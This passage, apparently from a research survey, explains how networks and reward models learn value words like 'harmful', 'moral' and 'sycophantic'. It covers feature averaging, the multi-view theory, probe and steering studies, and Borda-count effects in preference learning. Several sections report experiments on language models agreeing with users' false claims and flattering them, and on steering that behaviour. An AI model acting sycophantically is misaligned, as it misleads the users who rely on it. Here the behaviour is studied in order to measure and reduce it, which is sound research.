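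A feature-averaging network could not learn the harm table, for the same reason that no system of points could. It would score the punch, the jeer, the demolition and the teasing at zero and give a clear answer only for the withheld bonus. The theorem does not apply to this table, because some harmful and harmless cases share features and so are not at right angles.

As with SUSTAIN, a teacher who wants a network to separate the clusters could include many harmless cases that mix the features of different harms. Training on these cases would leave errors that the network could reduce only by learning combinations of features.

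Kawata, Matsutani and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure*, studied a harder kind of overlap. Their networks had to predict a number instead of answering yes or no. Each cluster had its own rule, and all the clusters also shared a rule that raised the number in some clusters and lowered it in others. Similarly, a belittling remark might make a classroom scene more harmful but show affection between old friends. Across all the clusters, the shared rule's effects cancelled out.

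Kawata and colleagues proved that an ordinary network fails to detect the clusters in this task, because it can treat the task only as a whole. A mixture of experts can detect them. It consists of several smaller networks, the experts, and a router that sends each case to some of them. Early in training, some experts happen to become slightly better at one cluster. The router learns to send them more cases from that cluster, and they can then learn its rule properly. Many large language models use mixtures of experts, but the proof covers much simpler networks trained in four separate stages. It shows that a network can find clusters without cluster labels, but it doesn't show that language models do so for value words.

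### Learning only some of the features

The multi-view theory began with a puzzle about combining networks. If researchers train ten networks of the same design on the same examples, the networks differ only in their random starting weights and other chance details of training. They usually reach nearly the same accuracy, yet the average of their outputs is clearly more accurate than any one of them.

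Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, explain this by supposing that most cases have several features, any one of which is enough to classify them. A picture of a car usually shows headlights, wheels and windows, though one taken from the front may show no wheels.

They illustrate the theory with two classes. Features v₁ and v₂ mark the first class, and v₃ and v₄ mark the second. In each class, 80% of cases have both features, 10% have only one of them, and 10% have only the other. Each case also contains a faint trace of a feature from the opposite class. Training then goes through three stages:

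1. The network quickly learns one feature for each class, say v₁ and v₃. Its random starting weights influence which ones.
2. These two features are enough to classify 90% of the training cases. Once the network gets a case right with confidence, that case has almost no further effect on the weights.
3. The other 10% are too few to teach the network v₂ and v₄. It memorises them instead, using accidental details of each case.

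The network now gets 100% of the training cases right but only 90% of new ones. A network learning "harm" from reports of bullying might go wrong in the same way. If most reports describe children who were both hit and mocked, it could learn only the signs of hitting. It would memorise the few reports that describe mockery without hitting, and then miss mockery in new reports.

Another network might learn the signs of mockery instead. If each network is equally likely to learn either feature of a class, the chance that ten networks all learn the same one is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 512, so ten networks combined will almost certainly include both. Allen-Zhu and Li proved a general version of this result for networks that choose among many classes. In cases with only one strong feature, a single network is wrong about half the time, while a combination of several is wrong at most 1% of the time.

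A single network can also learn the features that the combined network has learned, through a method called knowledge distillation. It trains on the same examples, but it learns to match the combined network's probabilities, such as "90% cat, 10% car", as well as the labels. Suppose an example of the first class contains a trace of v₄. The combined network gives the second class a small score because of that trace, while a network that has learned only v₃ gives it none. To match the score, the new network has to learn v₄, even if it already classifies every training example correctly. The probabilities therefore contain information about separate features that nobody has named.

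Allen-Zhu and Li compared these methods on CIFAR-100, a set of pictures of 100 kinds of object. The table shows the percentage of new pictures that networks of three sizes classified correctly.

| Network | One network | Ten networks combined | One network distilled from the ten | One network distilled from another single network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 71.7 | 76.9 | 73.7 | 73.1 |
| ResNet-28-2 | 76.4 | 81.1 | 79.0 | 78.1 |
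| ResNet-28-10 | 81.5 | 84.7 | 83.8 | 83.6 |

Size does not explain the combination's advantage, because accuracy fell to 68.9% for ResNet-34 and 73.2% for ResNet-28-2 when Allen-Zhu and Li trained ten networks together as one large network. Distillation from another single network may help because the two networks have learned partly different features, so the student ends up with features from both.

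In another experiment, they gave new networks only part of the information from a middle layer of a trained network. When the new networks received an eighth of it, the average accuracy of one kind of network fell from 76.1% to 69.2%, but the accuracy of the combination fell only from 79.6% to 78.2%. This fits the idea that a picture contains several sufficient features and that different networks find different ones.

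These networks chose among 100 labels rather than two. Allen-Zhu and Li say their theory also works with two classes if each class has more features, and that each network then learns only some of them. They did not test a word whose clusters people had identified in advance, so we can't tell from the CIFAR-100 figures which clusters a network would miss.

### Why one theory predicts a blend and the other a subset

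The theories make different assumptions about a typical case. In feature averaging, each case belongs to one cluster, and all the clusters are equally common. If a network had learned only one of five "yes" clusters, it would still be unsure about 80% of the "yes" cases, and these would keep changing its weights. In the multi-view theory, most cases have all the features of their class, so learning one feature removes most of the errors and leaves little pressure to learn another.

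| | Feature averaging | Multi-view theory |
|---|---|---|
| A typical case has | the features of one cluster | several features, each sufficient |
| Learning one feature corrects | one cluster | most of the class |
| Networks with different random starts learn | nearly the same average | different features |
| Likely mistakes | cases with many slight changes | cases whose only strong feature the network missed |

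The two networks also use different neurons. In Allen-Zhu and Li's, a neuron's response to a weak signal grows with the fourth power of the signal, so the speed at which it learns a feature grows with the third power of its current response. A feature with a 10% head start is learned about a third faster, since 1.1³ is about 1.33, and it can become much stronger than the others before the network has learned them. An ordinary ReLU gives a stronger feature no such advantage. Min and Vidal's modified neurons also favour whichever cluster is already closest, but in their data this leads different neurons to different clusters. Every cluster keeps producing errors until some neuron has learned it, so the network eventually learns them all.

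Examples of a real value word such as "harmful" probably combine its features in different ways. Many acts of bullying both injure and humiliate, while a withheld bonus may do neither. A network could learn a blend from some of these cases and miss a feature that nearly always occurs alongside one that is easier to learn. Developers could look for both problems by training several networks with different random starts. If the networks labeled the same cases of mockery differently, that would suggest they had learned different subsets of the features. If they all labeled the same harmless blends as harmful, they would be more likely to have averaged the features.

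One of Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments fits this distinction. Combining networks generally did not improve accuracy on artificial inputs drawn from a bell curve or a mixture of several bell curves, as we would expect if the networks had all learned the same average. But the labels came from another network's outputs, not from the clusters, so the experiment does not test feature averaging directly.

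### Rare groups behind a good overall score

A network can miss a rare cluster and still have an excellent overall score, and ordinary testing may not reveal the failure. If one message in 200 threatens to withhold someone's wages, a random test set of 1,000 messages would contain about five such threats, too few to measure how well the network recognises them.

Medical researchers call this problem hidden stratification. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that looked for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. It ranked an X-ray with a collapsed lung above one without 87% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 94% for patients who already had a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition, but only 77% for patients without one,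 who still needed treatment.

A network can use the drain to recognize a collapsed lung, just as it can use wheels to recognize a car. If most of the positive examples show a drain, the network can eliminate most of its errors without learning what an untreated collapsed lung looks like. The multi-view theory is one possible explanation for worse performance on untreated cases, but some of those cases may also be harder to see. If so, even a network that had learned all the relevant features would do worse on them.

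Once researchers have found a neglected group, they can give it more weight in training. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Nimit Sohoni and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way to do this without cluster labels. The method trains one network on the broad labels, looks for clusters in its internal activity within each class, and then trains a second network to reduce its error on whichever cluster it handles worst. This raised accuracy on the worst-performing real subgroup by up to 22 percentage points over standard training. The method can work only if the first network's internal activity differs between the groups, even though the broad labels don't distinguish them.

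### What a network may already contain

Sohoni's method would find nothing if feature averaging were complete, because all the "yes" neurons would point in the same direction and members of different "yes" clusters would produce almost the same activity. Larger networks do not seem to lose the clusters so thoroughly. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (2023) reports an experiment in which ResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-10 with broad labels in place of the original ones. Even after very long training, the activity in the last layer still reflected the finer kinds of object, and an automatic clustering method could reconstruct the original labels from it.

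New layers trained with two labels can still blend clusters that are already present in a network's activity. Li and colleagues tested this with CLIP, a model already trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP turns each picture into a list of numbers, and CIFAR-10 pictures of the same kind of object already had similar lists. They then trained a small two-layer network on these lists. With two labels, it learned averages of the five kinds of object in each class, and with ten labels it learned a separate detector for each kind.

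This matters for reward models because developers usually make them by adding an output layer to a pretrained language model. If that layer only computes a weighted sum, it cannot contain separate detectors. But the earlier layers can combine features before the sum, and developers often train those layers too, so the CLIP result does not establish what a reward model learns. It is still a reason to check whether the score depends on the clusters that a probe finds.

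When a network's answers ignore information it has learned, a developer can sometimes correct this by retraining only the last layer. Polina Kirichenko, Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson showed this in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). In one test, networks had to tell water birds from land birds in pictures where the background usually matched the bird. The networks relied on the background but had also learned to recognise the birds. Retraining the last layer on a small set of pictures where the background didn't predict the type of bird was enough to make the networks rely on the bird instead.

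In 2024, Min and Vidal also tested their modified neurons on pretrained features. They put 256 kinds of object into ten arbitrary groups and trained a small network to predict an object's group from the features that a trained ResNet152 produced for it. The network was more accurate and more robust with the modified neurons than with ordinary ones.

Broad labels do not always make a network's internal representations worse. In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026), researchers began with AlexNet, an image network trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object. They found the main directions along which its activity varied, used them to sort pictures into four broad classes, and trained a new network from scratch on those four labels. The classes overlapped in the original network's activity but were well separated in the new one's.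 The researchers conclude that the new network organised the pictures differently, rather than just learning a coarser version of the 1,000 classes.

These four labels followed large differences among the pictures, whereas Li and colleagues' two labels put cats with aeroplanes and dogs with trucks. A word like "harmful" may be closer to Li and colleagues' labels, since a cruel joke can be much more like a friendly joke than like a punch. If so, how the labels divide the cases could matter as much as how many labels there are.

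### Several prototypes for one word

Prototypical networks, which Jake Snell and colleagues introduced in 2017, represent each class by one average. Training adjusts the space in which the network compares cases so that the nearest average is the right one as often as possible. If a class contains very different things, training must either move them close together in that space or leave the class with an average that describes none of them well. Developers can also build a classifier that allows a class to have several clusters.

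In *Infinite Mixture Prototypes for Few-Shot Learning*, Kelsey Allen and colleagues (2019) represent each class with as many averages as it needs. A labelled example starts a new cluster if it is further than a set threshold from every existing cluster of its class. A very high threshold would make the method a prototype learner, and a very low one would make it an exemplar learner. Unlike SUSTAIN, the method can split a class even when a single cluster would have caused no mistakes.

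Allen and colleagues tested this on handwritten characters. The learner had to say which alphabet each character came from, without being told which characters were the same letter. This resembles learning "harmful" without cluster labels, because one alphabet contains many letters that look nothing alike. Infinite mixture prototypes were 25 percentage points more accurate than prototypical networks on this task, and did about as well or slightly better on standard tests, where each class was a single character or kind of object.

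The method still depends on how the space measures similarity. If a network places a cruel joke next to a friendly one, no threshold will separate them without also splitting many groups that belong together. The method also cannot create a cluster for a kind of harm that is missing from the examples. It can keep a rare kind that appears only once, because a single example starts a new cluster if it is distant enough from the others. A mislabelled example would start a cluster in the same way, so someone would have to check the small clusters and decide which ones the word should cover.

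## Do language models keep the clusters under a value word apart?

Small networks trained on yes-or-no labels can blend the clusters under a word or miss some of them. Before any training in making judgments, language models learn to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text, which describes punches, insults and unpaid wages in quite different ways. Their internal activity may therefore keep the clusters apart even without cluster labels.

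Researchers have looked for such clusters under two value words, "moral" and "sycophantic". A sycophantic model tells users what they want to hear, for example by agreeing with a mistake or overpraising a mediocre poem.

### Collapse, isolation and integration

Suppose a researcher trains a separate probe for each cluster under a word. Each probe's weights define a direction, as a neuron's do, and the cosine between two directions measures how similar they are. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, describes three possible results:

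- Collapse: all the directions are nearly the same, with cosines close to 1. The model registers that something moral is at stake, but not what.
- Isolation: the directions are at right angles, with cosines close to 0. The model distinguishes the clusters, but nothing connects them.
- Integration: the directions differ but have a part in common, so the cosines fall in between.

For example, a model's activity might consist of three numbers, the first rising for any moral matter, the second for cruelty and the third for cheating. A cruelty probe might have the weights (1, 2, 0) and a cheating probe (1, 0, 2). Multiplying the matching weights and adding the results gives 1, and dividing that by the product of the probes' lengths, √5 each, gives a cosine of 0.2. The cosine would be 0 if the probes ignored the general moral number and 1 if they used only that number.

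### Six probes for six moral foundations

Reblitz-Richardson took the clusters from a version of Moral Foundations Theory that adds liberty to the usual five foundations. Another language model wrote 240 pairs of sentences, 40 for each foundation. Each pair matched a moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. Reblitz-Richardson trained each probe on 32 pairs to tell moral sentences from neutral ones, then tested it on the other 8.

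The main model was OLMo-2 1B, which has about 1.5 billion parameters and processes text in 16 successive layers. Its probes made almost no mistakes. The average cosine between the probes' directions was about 0.26, an angle of 75 degrees. If each moral direction consisted of a part common to all of them and a part unique to it, the common part would account for about a quarter of its squared length. Reblitz-Richardson then repeated the procedure with six non-moral concepts, such as tense, grammaticality and formality, and got an average cosine of only 0.013. The greater overlap among the moral directions is the pattern expected under integration.

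Two concepts' directions can look similar just because they were computed with the same neutral sentences. If every concept shares one neutral set, each direction runs from the same neutral average, n, to that concept's own average, m. Suppose all these averages have length 1 and lie at right angles to one another. Then (m₁ − n) · (m₂ − n) = n · n = 1, and each direction has length √2, so the cosine is 1/2 even though the concepts have nothing in common. Reblitz-Richardson measured 0.53 when six non-moral probes shared one neutral set. The moral probes each had their own neutral sentences, so this effect cannot explain their 0.26.

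The common part may reflect emotion rather than anything specifically moral, since cruelty, cheating and betrayal are all upsetting. A set of upsetting but non-moral sentences, each paired with a neutral one, could settle the question. Reblitz-Richardson proposes this control but did not run it.

Reblitz-Richardson also re-estimated the directions in a larger model, OLMo-2 7B, using 30 short scenarios that psychologists had written and tested. The new directions also had a common part. But the "care" direction from the scenarios had a cosine of only 0.19 with the one from the original sentences, and the figures for the other foundations ranged from 0.07 to 0.21. By comparison, directions for different foundations from the original sentences, calculated in the same way, had an average cosine of about 0.41. Five scenarios per foundation give a noisy estimate, but a direction that represented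 only care should not depend so much on who wrote the sentences.

Reblitz-Richardson also tested 300 dilemmas in which two foundations conflict, 20 for each pair. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because the official procedure would prolong the pain, so care conflicts with authority. A new probe learned a direction for each of the 15 kinds of dilemma. At the best layer for each kind, an average of 11.8% of that direction's squared length lay in the plane of the two conflicting foundations, compared with 4.4% for planes formed by two other foundations. The two figures should have been about the same if the model had only a general signal of moral concern, so its activity seems to reflect which concerns are involved.

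However, nearly 90% of each dilemma direction lay outside the plane. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that much of this represents the conflict itself. Some of it could also be style, because the dilemmas are little stories, or noise, because each probe was trained on only 16 pairs.

The common part of the foundations seems to form early in training, and the foundations then gradually separate. In OLMo-2 1B, the average cosine rose from 0.06 at the start to 0.34 after 5,000 steps, then fell slowly to 0.29 by step 36,000. All of these results come from small models that one organisation trained on similar text, and 32 pairs are few for a probe with 2,049 parameters.

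### Do the models sort moral cases as people do?

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and reported a closer match with human judgement. They collected about 200 one-sentence scenarios for each of five moral foundations, and a similar number about people who break a social convention without doing anything immoral. For each foundation, they calculated the direction from a model's average activity on the convention scenarios to its average activity on that foundation's scenarios. They also gave the models Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation, and checked whether posts labelled "care", for example, lay further along the care direction than non-moral posts.

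In all seven models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, posts labelled with a foundation lay further along that foundation's direction than non-moral posts did, but the differences were modest. In the best of these models, a post with the relevant label lay further along than a non-moral post 66% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. For loyalty, the median across the seven models was only 56%. Yu and colleagues also chose the best layer for each model and foundation, which somewhat inflates the figures.

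This kind of match with human judgement is compatible with Reblitz-Richardson's results, because the two studies mainly tested different things. Yu and colleagues tested whether each direction carries over to posts that people have sorted. Reblitz-Richardson tested whether the directions are arranged as the psychological theory predicts, with care, fairness and liberty in one group and loyalty, authority and sanctity in another. The cosines showed no sign of these groups, although with only six foundations the statistical test could not have reached the usual significance threshold. Yu and colleagues did not find the groups either when they measured the distances between foundations.

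The two studies even agree on several details.

| Relation between foundations | Reblitz-Richardson (OLMo-2 1B, layer 7) | Yu and colleagues (14 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty and authority | Most similar pair, cosine 0.33 | Very close in all 14 |
| Fairness | Cosine of 0.29 with authority, 0.26 with care | Closer to authority than to care in 12 |
| Sanctity | Less similar to the others than average | Far from the others in 12 |

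They seem to disagree about sanctity. Reblitz-Richardson pairs it with care because a clustering method grouped the two at 10 of the 16 layers. But at all three layers for which Reblitz-Richardson lists every cosine, care and sanctity are less alike than the average pair, so the method may have grouped them only because both are unlike the rest. Differences of a few hundredths between cosines could also be noise.

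Yu and colleagues argue that separate directions support theories with several moral foundations over the view that all moral judgement concerns harm. This conclusion is too strong, because the harm view also allows for separate clusters of harms.

They also looked for clusters inside a foundation, which is closer to the question of whether injury and humiliation are separate kinds of harm. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a model's activity as a sum of a few features chosen from many thousands. They report that one Llama model has separate features for physical suffering and emotional distress, but the evidence for a split within care is weak. The feature they cite for emotional distress appears in their own list under organisational management, with a passage about maintenance procedures as its example. In another model, one of the "care" features responds to descriptions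 of low-calorie food.

### Agreement and praise

A model can be sycophantic by agreeing with a false claim or by flattering the user. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested whether these two behaviors have separate directions. Most of their examples were simple questions with a user's opinion attached, such as the belief that 18 − 12 is 5. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly when the user offered no opinion, so a wrong answer could not come from ignorance. They also varied whether the reply praised the user.

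They found each direction by taking a difference in means:

direction = average activity when the behaviour is present − average activity when it is absent.

If the averages were (5, 2, 1) with praise and (1, 2, 1) without it, the direction for praise would be (4, 0, 0). Subtracting the averages cancels out anything equally common in both sets of examples and, unlike a probe, needs no training.

In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for agreeing with false claims and agreeing with true ones had a cosine of about 0.99. The cosine fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat in the last layers. The direction for praise had a cosine below 0.2 with both throughout. The early layers seem to represent agreement of any kind, and later layers seem to also represent whether the claim is true.

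Vennemeyer and colleagues then steered the models by adding a multiple of one direction to each model's activity while it wrote its reply. The table gives the average change in the steered behaviour, in percentage points, with the largest change in either of the other two behaviours in brackets.

| Model | Agreement with false claims | Agreement with true claims | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 (1.0) | 8.7 (0.4) | 9.3 (0.4) |
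| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 (1.5) | 4.1 (0.2) | 3.9 (0.0) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 (0.6) | 7.6 (2.2) | 38.8 (7.9) |

Agreeing with a true claim is not sycophantic, so the split between true and false claims shows only that the model's activity separates sycophantic agreement from similar agreement that isn't sycophantic. The evidence for two clusters under "sycophantic" is the contrast between agreement with false claims and praise, and steering supports this contrast in all three models.

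A reply that agrees with a false claim is itself false, so the direction for false agreement may partly represent saying something untrue. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how this direction relates to honesty and deception.

The effects were weaker in more natural material. One test used common misconceptions, such as the rumour of a secret military base under Denver Airport. Steering false agreement changed false agreement 4.5 times as much as any other behaviour, and the ratio for true agreement was 2.9. In another test, a user pressed a false belief over several turns. Steering towards false agreement made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, while steering with the true-agreement direction made a difference of only 0.02 turns. But the two directions had similar effects on how often the model changed its mind (0.14 and 0.10 more times per conversation). Neither test contains much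 praise, so the evidence that praise is separate comes mainly from the artificial examples.

### One direction for two kinds of sycophancy

In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) divided agreement into two subtypes and found a direction shared by both in one of the two models they studied. In factual sycophancy, a model first corrects a false claim, such as that the Nile flows out of the Atlantic, and then gives way when the user objects. In opinion sycophancy, it first declines to endorse a strong opinion and then adopts it when the user objects. For each model and subtype, they collected 500 conversations in which the model gave way and 500 in which it did not.

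They trained a probe on one subtype and tested it on the other, then did the same with steering. The probe columns show the percentage of the time a probe ranked a sycophantic reply above a non-sycophantic one. The steering columns show the largest change in the sycophancy rate, in percentage points.

| Model and subtype tested | Probe trained on same subtype | Probe trained on other subtype | Probe trained on both | Steering with own direction | Steering with other subtype's direction |
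|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, factual | 98 | 87 | 98 | 68 | 64 |
| Gemma-3-12B, opinion | 93 | 91 | 95 | 80 | 82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 91 | 70 | 92 | 22 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, opinion | 92 | 61 | 92 | 59 | 19 |

In Gemma, the two steering directions had a cosine similarity of 0.84, and each worked about equally well for both subtypes. In Llama, the cosine similarity was −0.11, and each direction worked much better for its own subtype. Models can therefore differ in how separately they represent the same two subtypes of a word.

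The shared direction in Gemma could reflect similar wording in its replies. In the examples that Baez and colleagues print, Gemma gives in on both facts and opinions by telling users that they are right to object. A simple classifier that used only word counts from the replies reached 97% on factual cases and 91% on opinions, nearly as good as the probes. The steering results are harder to explain by wording alone. Steering with Gemma's direction for factual sycophancy also changed how often it endorsed opinions, so whatever the direction represents affects both subtypes.

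### Three motives for agreeing

People may agree with someone out of warmth, to win favour or to avoid a quarrel. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, looked for these three kinds of agreement in Gemma-2-9B. They wrote 948 situations involving social pressure and gave each to the model with four instructions. Three of the instructions each described a person with one of these motives, and the fourth described a balanced, honest person. In one situation, a doctor praises a patient who has private doubts about her treatment. With each of the three motive instructions, the model's response accepted the praise and didn't mention the doubts.

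Probes identified the mode with 100% accuracy from layer 14 onwards. Another language model, given only the replies, chose the correct instruction from five options 57.8% of the time. Jain and colleagues conclude that the modes are distinct inside the model even though the replies look alike.

But the instructions differ, and a probe could score 100% by detecting which one the model was given. Jain and colleagues therefore wrote 80 new situations with no instruction about personality, and new probes still identified the three modes with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18. However, each mode had its own trigger: a vulnerable person seeking reassurance, a promotion at stake, or a threat of retaliation. The probes may have detected the situation rather than a way of being sycophantic. The original probes were only 35% accurate on the new situations, where guessing would give 33%. After an adjustment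 for the overall difference between the two sets, their accuracy was 58% at layer 18 and 82% at layer 22.

The three modes also have much in common. Jain and colleagues subtracted the activity under the neutral instruction from the activity under each motive, and the resulting directions had cosines of 0.63 to 0.87 with one another. Some of this similarity comes from the method, since subtracting the same baseline can produce a cosine of about 0.5 between unrelated concepts. The rest suggests one main direction for giving way, with smaller differences by motive. This is closer to the result for Gemma-3-12B than to the sharp split between agreement and praise.

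### Does the model use what a probe finds?

In all five studies, the researchers chose which subtypes to look for. A probe can learn almost any distinction that affects a model's activity, even one unrelated to the value word. For example, a probe could probably separate complaints about dogs from complaints about cars, but this would not make them two kinds of complaint in any interesting sense.

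A probe's accuracy can be misleading. In Baez and colleagues' results for Gemma, a probe could tell factual from opinion sycophancy almost perfectly, even though the two share a direction. Suppose one number in the model's activity is 0 for facts and 1 for opinions, and another is 1 when the model gives way and 0 when it doesn't. A probe could then use the first number to tell the two kinds of sycophancy apart, even though the second number is the same for both.

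| | Model holds firm | Model gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Opinion | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |

The topic number separates the subtypes perfectly, but the step from holding firm to giving way is (0, 1) in both rows. To show that a model has two kinds of sycophancy, a researcher has to compare these steps, as Baez and colleagues did, or change one kind without changing the other.

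Reblitz-Richardson also used an automatic method to group the moral sentences by their activity in OLMo-2 7B, without supplying any labels. The groups barely matched the foundations. The best score was 0.03, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. A probe trained with labels can find the information about foundations, but other differences among the sentences are larger.

Steering gives better evidence than probes, because it changes what the model does. Yu and colleagues steered their 14 models along each foundation's direction and scored the models' answers to a standard moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the foundation's score rose steadily as they added more of its direction and fell as they subtracted it. This result covers only the steered foundation, so it does not show whether the other four scores stayed the same. Reblitz-Richardson's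 steering experiments lack a comparison with random directions, which might have had similar effects.

Even successful steering shows only that a direction can produce a behaviour, not that the model normally relies on it. Jain and colleagues tested both. Adding eight directions for the favour-seeking mode to a neutral run reproduced 98% of that mode's effect on the output. Removing mode-specific directions, even 32 at a time, had less than 7% of the effect of deleting the whole layer's output, after they allowed for the effect of removing random directions. The model may carry the same information in several places, so that what remains makes up for what was removed.

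### From separate subtypes to the undivided word

Suppose a developer has only yes-or-no labels for "sycophantic" and calculates a single difference in means. If half the sycophantic examples are false agreement and half are praise, and the comparison examples are alike for both, the result is the average of the two separate directions. If those directions are equally long and at right angles, the average has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so steering along it changes both behaviours. Vennemeyer and colleagues similarly explain how earlier researchers could steer "sycophancy" as if it were one thing.

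The single direction depends on the mix of examples, though. If 90% of them are false agreement and 10% are praise, it has a cosine of 0.99 with false agreement and 0.11 with praise. Steering against it would make the model less likely to agree with mistakes but leave it almost as flattering as before. Training produces the same blending in a small network through feature averaging, but here the researcher produces it by averaging the examples.

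A probe that blends two clusters can still score well on an ordinary test. In Llama, factual and opinion sycophancy have nearly perpendicular directions, yet a single probe trained on both without subtype labels scored 92% on each, matching the specialised probes. Separating the directions helped when Baez and colleagues tried to reduce sycophancy without damaging the replies. A single combined direction brought the factual rate down to 11% and the opinion rate to 14%, while two separate directions brought them down to 9% and 7%. Two adjustable directions have more freedom than one, so some improvement was likely in any case.

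All these methods leave the model unchanged. Training a model on an undivided label would change its internal activity, and might push the clusters together or pull them apart. Yu and colleagues compared models before and after instruction training. The contrast between moral and conventional cases became clearer for care in Llama-3.1-8B, but weakened for all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B. Developers did not train these models on the single word "moral", however, so the comparison cannot show what such training would do.

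Researchers could directly test whether a model's existing directions determine how far this kind of training spreads. They would train Gemma and Llama, which differ in how they represent factual and opinion sycophancy, to avoid replies labelled "sycophantic", using only factual examples. They would then measure how often each model still adopts the user's opinions. If the directions determine the spread, opinion sycophancy should fall sharply in Gemma and much less in Llama. If it fell equally in both, the directions would be a poor guide to what a model learns from the word.

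## What is learned when labellers have different clusters in mind?

"Good" can cover both candour and kindness. When two people label the same responses, one may be judging only candour and the other only kindness. If neither says which, a reward model must fit both sets of judgements with a single score.

Most reward models learn from choices instead of yes-or-no labels. A labeller reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one, which is often easier than deciding whether either is good.

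### From choices to scores

A reward model gives each response a score, r. The usual link between scores and choices is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

chance that a labeller prefers a to b = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)).

Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring one 73%, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the model to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each choice is minus the natural logarithm of the chance the model gave it. If response a leads response b by 1, picking a adds 0.31 to the total penalty and picking b adds 1.31.

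The formula treats all labellers as noisy judges of the same thing. If 60% of them prefer a to b, the best-fitting lead for a is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The lead is the same whether every labeller leans slightly towards a, or 60% are certain that a is better and 40% are certain that b is.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's input. It could be the labeller's income, the instructions they followed, or the cluster of "good" they had in mind.

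### Why the compromise wins

Suppose someone asks a chatbot what it thinks of their poem. Response x bluntly lists every flaw, y gently points out the main ones, and z is empty praise. Sixty per cent of labellers judge by candour and rank x over y over z. The other 40% judge by kindness and rank y over z over x, because they think taking the poem seriously is kinder than flattery, and flattery is kinder than bluntness. The table shows how often each response beats the others, and the scores that best fit these choices when z's score is set at 0.

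| Response | Beats x | Beats y | Beats z | Total | Best-fitting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x (blunt) | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.24 |
| y (gentle) | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.55 |
| z (praise) | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.4 | 0 |

The gentle response ranks first, although most labellers prefer the blunt one. The fitted model predicts that 58% of labellers would choose y over x, but only 40% do.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that ordinary preference learning ranks options by their totals. Dividing an option's total by its number of opponents gives that option's average chance of beating another, called the Borda count after an eighteenth-century voting rule. In the example, the Borda counts are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2. The result holds when data is unlimited, every pair is compared equally often, and the model can give any score to any option.

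Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short version of the proof and trace its main step to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. When the scores fit as well as possible, no small change to one option's score can reduce the penalty, which requires the model's predicted chances for that option to add up to its actual total. For x, the model predicts a 42% chance of beating y and a 78% chance of beating z. Both figures are wrong, but they add up to the correct total, 1.2. An option with a higher score always has a higher predicted total, so the scores must rank the options in the same order as their actual totals.

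Borda count favours responses that most people find acceptable over responses that some love and others reject. A nervous poet may need this, but critics say the rule rewards blandness. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that Borda count can also pass over an option that beats every other option head-to-head. In the example, x beats both y and z by 60% to 40%.

The winner also depends on which other responses are compared. Without z, x would beat y. If the developer draws pairs at random from a pool of responses, y comes first only when z makes up more than a fifth of the pool. The reward model's trade-off between candour and kindness therefore depends partly on how often some other model happened to write empty praise.

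Halpern and colleagues note that many developers first replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice. This ranks responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote, so x would win. The training data would then contain no record of the 40% who judged by kindness.

Labellers can also change the result by misreporting their preferences. If the candour group pretended to prefer z to y, y's total would fall to 0.8 and x would win.

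### Choices do not reveal how much people benefit

A developer might want the response that benefits people most on average. The table gives two sets of made-up benefits, both consistent with the choices above.

| | Candour group (60%): x, y, z | Kindness group (40%): x, y, z | Average: x, y, z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 10, 1, 0 | 0, 2, 1 | 6.0, 1.4, 0.4 |
| Second set | 2, 1, 0 | 0, 10, 1 | 1.2, 4.6, 0.4 |

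In the first set, x has by far the highest average, but the learned ranking puts y first. In the second, putting y first is correct. The learner gets the same data in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of average benefits from choices alone, however many choices there are. Learning from numerical ratings would give the averages, provided that the same rating meant the same benefit for everyone.

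Borda count ignores strength of feeling because it depends only on how many options a response beats in each person's ranking. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. The few who need the grant would benefit greatly, but the chatbot learns to mention it less. Ignoring strength of feeling can also be a safeguard, because a system that followed whoever felt most strongly could be dangerous.

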